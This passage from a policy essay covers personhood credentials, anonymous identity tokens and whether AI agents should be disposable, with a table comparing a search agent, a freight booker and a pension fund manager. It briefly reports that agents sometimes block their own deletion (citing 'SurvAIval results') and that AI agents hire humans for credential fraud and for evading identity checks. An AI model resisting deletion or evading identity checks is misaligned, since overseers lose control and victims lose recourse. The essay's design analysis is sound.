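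Suspension deters misconduct, but it doesn't compensate victims. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that a victim can't sue someone without knowing who they are, and that a personhood credential alone won't reveal this. A marketplace that accepts pseudonymous operators should therefore also require a deposit or insurance.

Adler and colleagues want several issuers, so that no single government or company can shut someone out. This weakens the limit, because if a marketplace accepts five issuers, one person may be able to return four times after the first suspension. A dishonest issuer can also create credentials for people who don't exist. Around 850 million people have no official identity document, so a scheme based on government documents would exclude many of them.

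The newest attempts rely on digital identity wallets, which every EU country must offer by the end of December 2026. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) proposes using these wallets to give each person a limited number of anonymous tokens. The issuer signs the tokens blindly, as in Friedman and Resnick's scheme, and a person uses up one token to open a session on a website. If a site accepts tokens from three issuers that each allow 10 per person, one person should be able to appear as at most 30 visitors before the tokens expire.

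The wallets can't yet enforce that limit, because a user can delete a pseudonym and get another. The tokens also don't identify returning visitors, so a website couldn't attach a track record to them. Porcelli wants later wallets to give each person one pseudonym per site per period, but the technical standards don't support this yet.

People can also sell access to their credentials. This made Idena, a blockchain project that checked for real humans with tests everyone took at the same time, much less useful as a count of people. By May 2022, 23 groups controlled at least about 40 per cent of its accounts, and some paid participants for their keys. Porcelli also cites a marketplace where AI agents hire humans, for a median of $25, for tasks including credential fraud and getting around identity checks. If a second identity costs anything like that, a one-per-person rule can stop spam and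 casual cheating, but not someone who could steal £70,000.

### Choosing for three agents

Whether an agent should be disposable depends on how much harm it can do, whether anyone can undo that harm, how much privacy its users need, and how long they will depend on it. The table applies these criteria to an agent that runs one web search, the freight agent, and an agent that manages a pension fund.

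| | One-off web search | Freight booker | Pension fund manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stakes | A few wasted minutes | A lost load or stolen payment | The retirement income of thousands of people |
| Can someone undo a mistake? | Yes, by searching again | Partly, since a new lorry may arrive too late | Often not, once it has sold at a bad price |
| Privacy need | High, because a search can reveal an illness or a job hunt | Low for the company, moderate for shippers | High for members, low for the manager |
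| Length of relationship | Minutes | Months or years | Decades |
| **Running copy** | Delete it after the search | Use a fresh one for each job | Replace it only with a tested successor |
| **Memory** | None | Checked notes on hauliers and routes | A full history stored outside the agent |
| **Credential** | At most, an anonymous proof that a person is behind it | One booking, expiring the same day | One trade within set limits, with human approval for large ones |
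| **Who carries the record** | Nobody | The company, with results for each configuration | A licensed company and named trustees |

The web search agent should be fully disposable, because a stranger who read a record of its searches would learn far more about the user than about the agent. The developer can still measure how often its model gives wrong answers without knowing who asked.

The pension fund's model will also need replacing many times over the decades, but the agent's history should never disappear. The trustees should be able to put the agent into a restricted mode that stops new trades, since deleting it halfway through a large sale could leave the fund exposed. The SurvAIval results suggest that agents are also less likely to block a restriction than a deletion.

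Some agents don't fit any of these columns. One that buys medicine every month for someone with a private diagnosis needs both secrecy and a long relationship. If it always used the same pseudonym at the same pharmacy, the pharmacist could notice a dangerous combination of drugs without connecting the purchases to anything else the patient does. If the harm could be severe and permanent, someone outside the transaction, such as the patient's doctor, should also know whose pseudonym it is.
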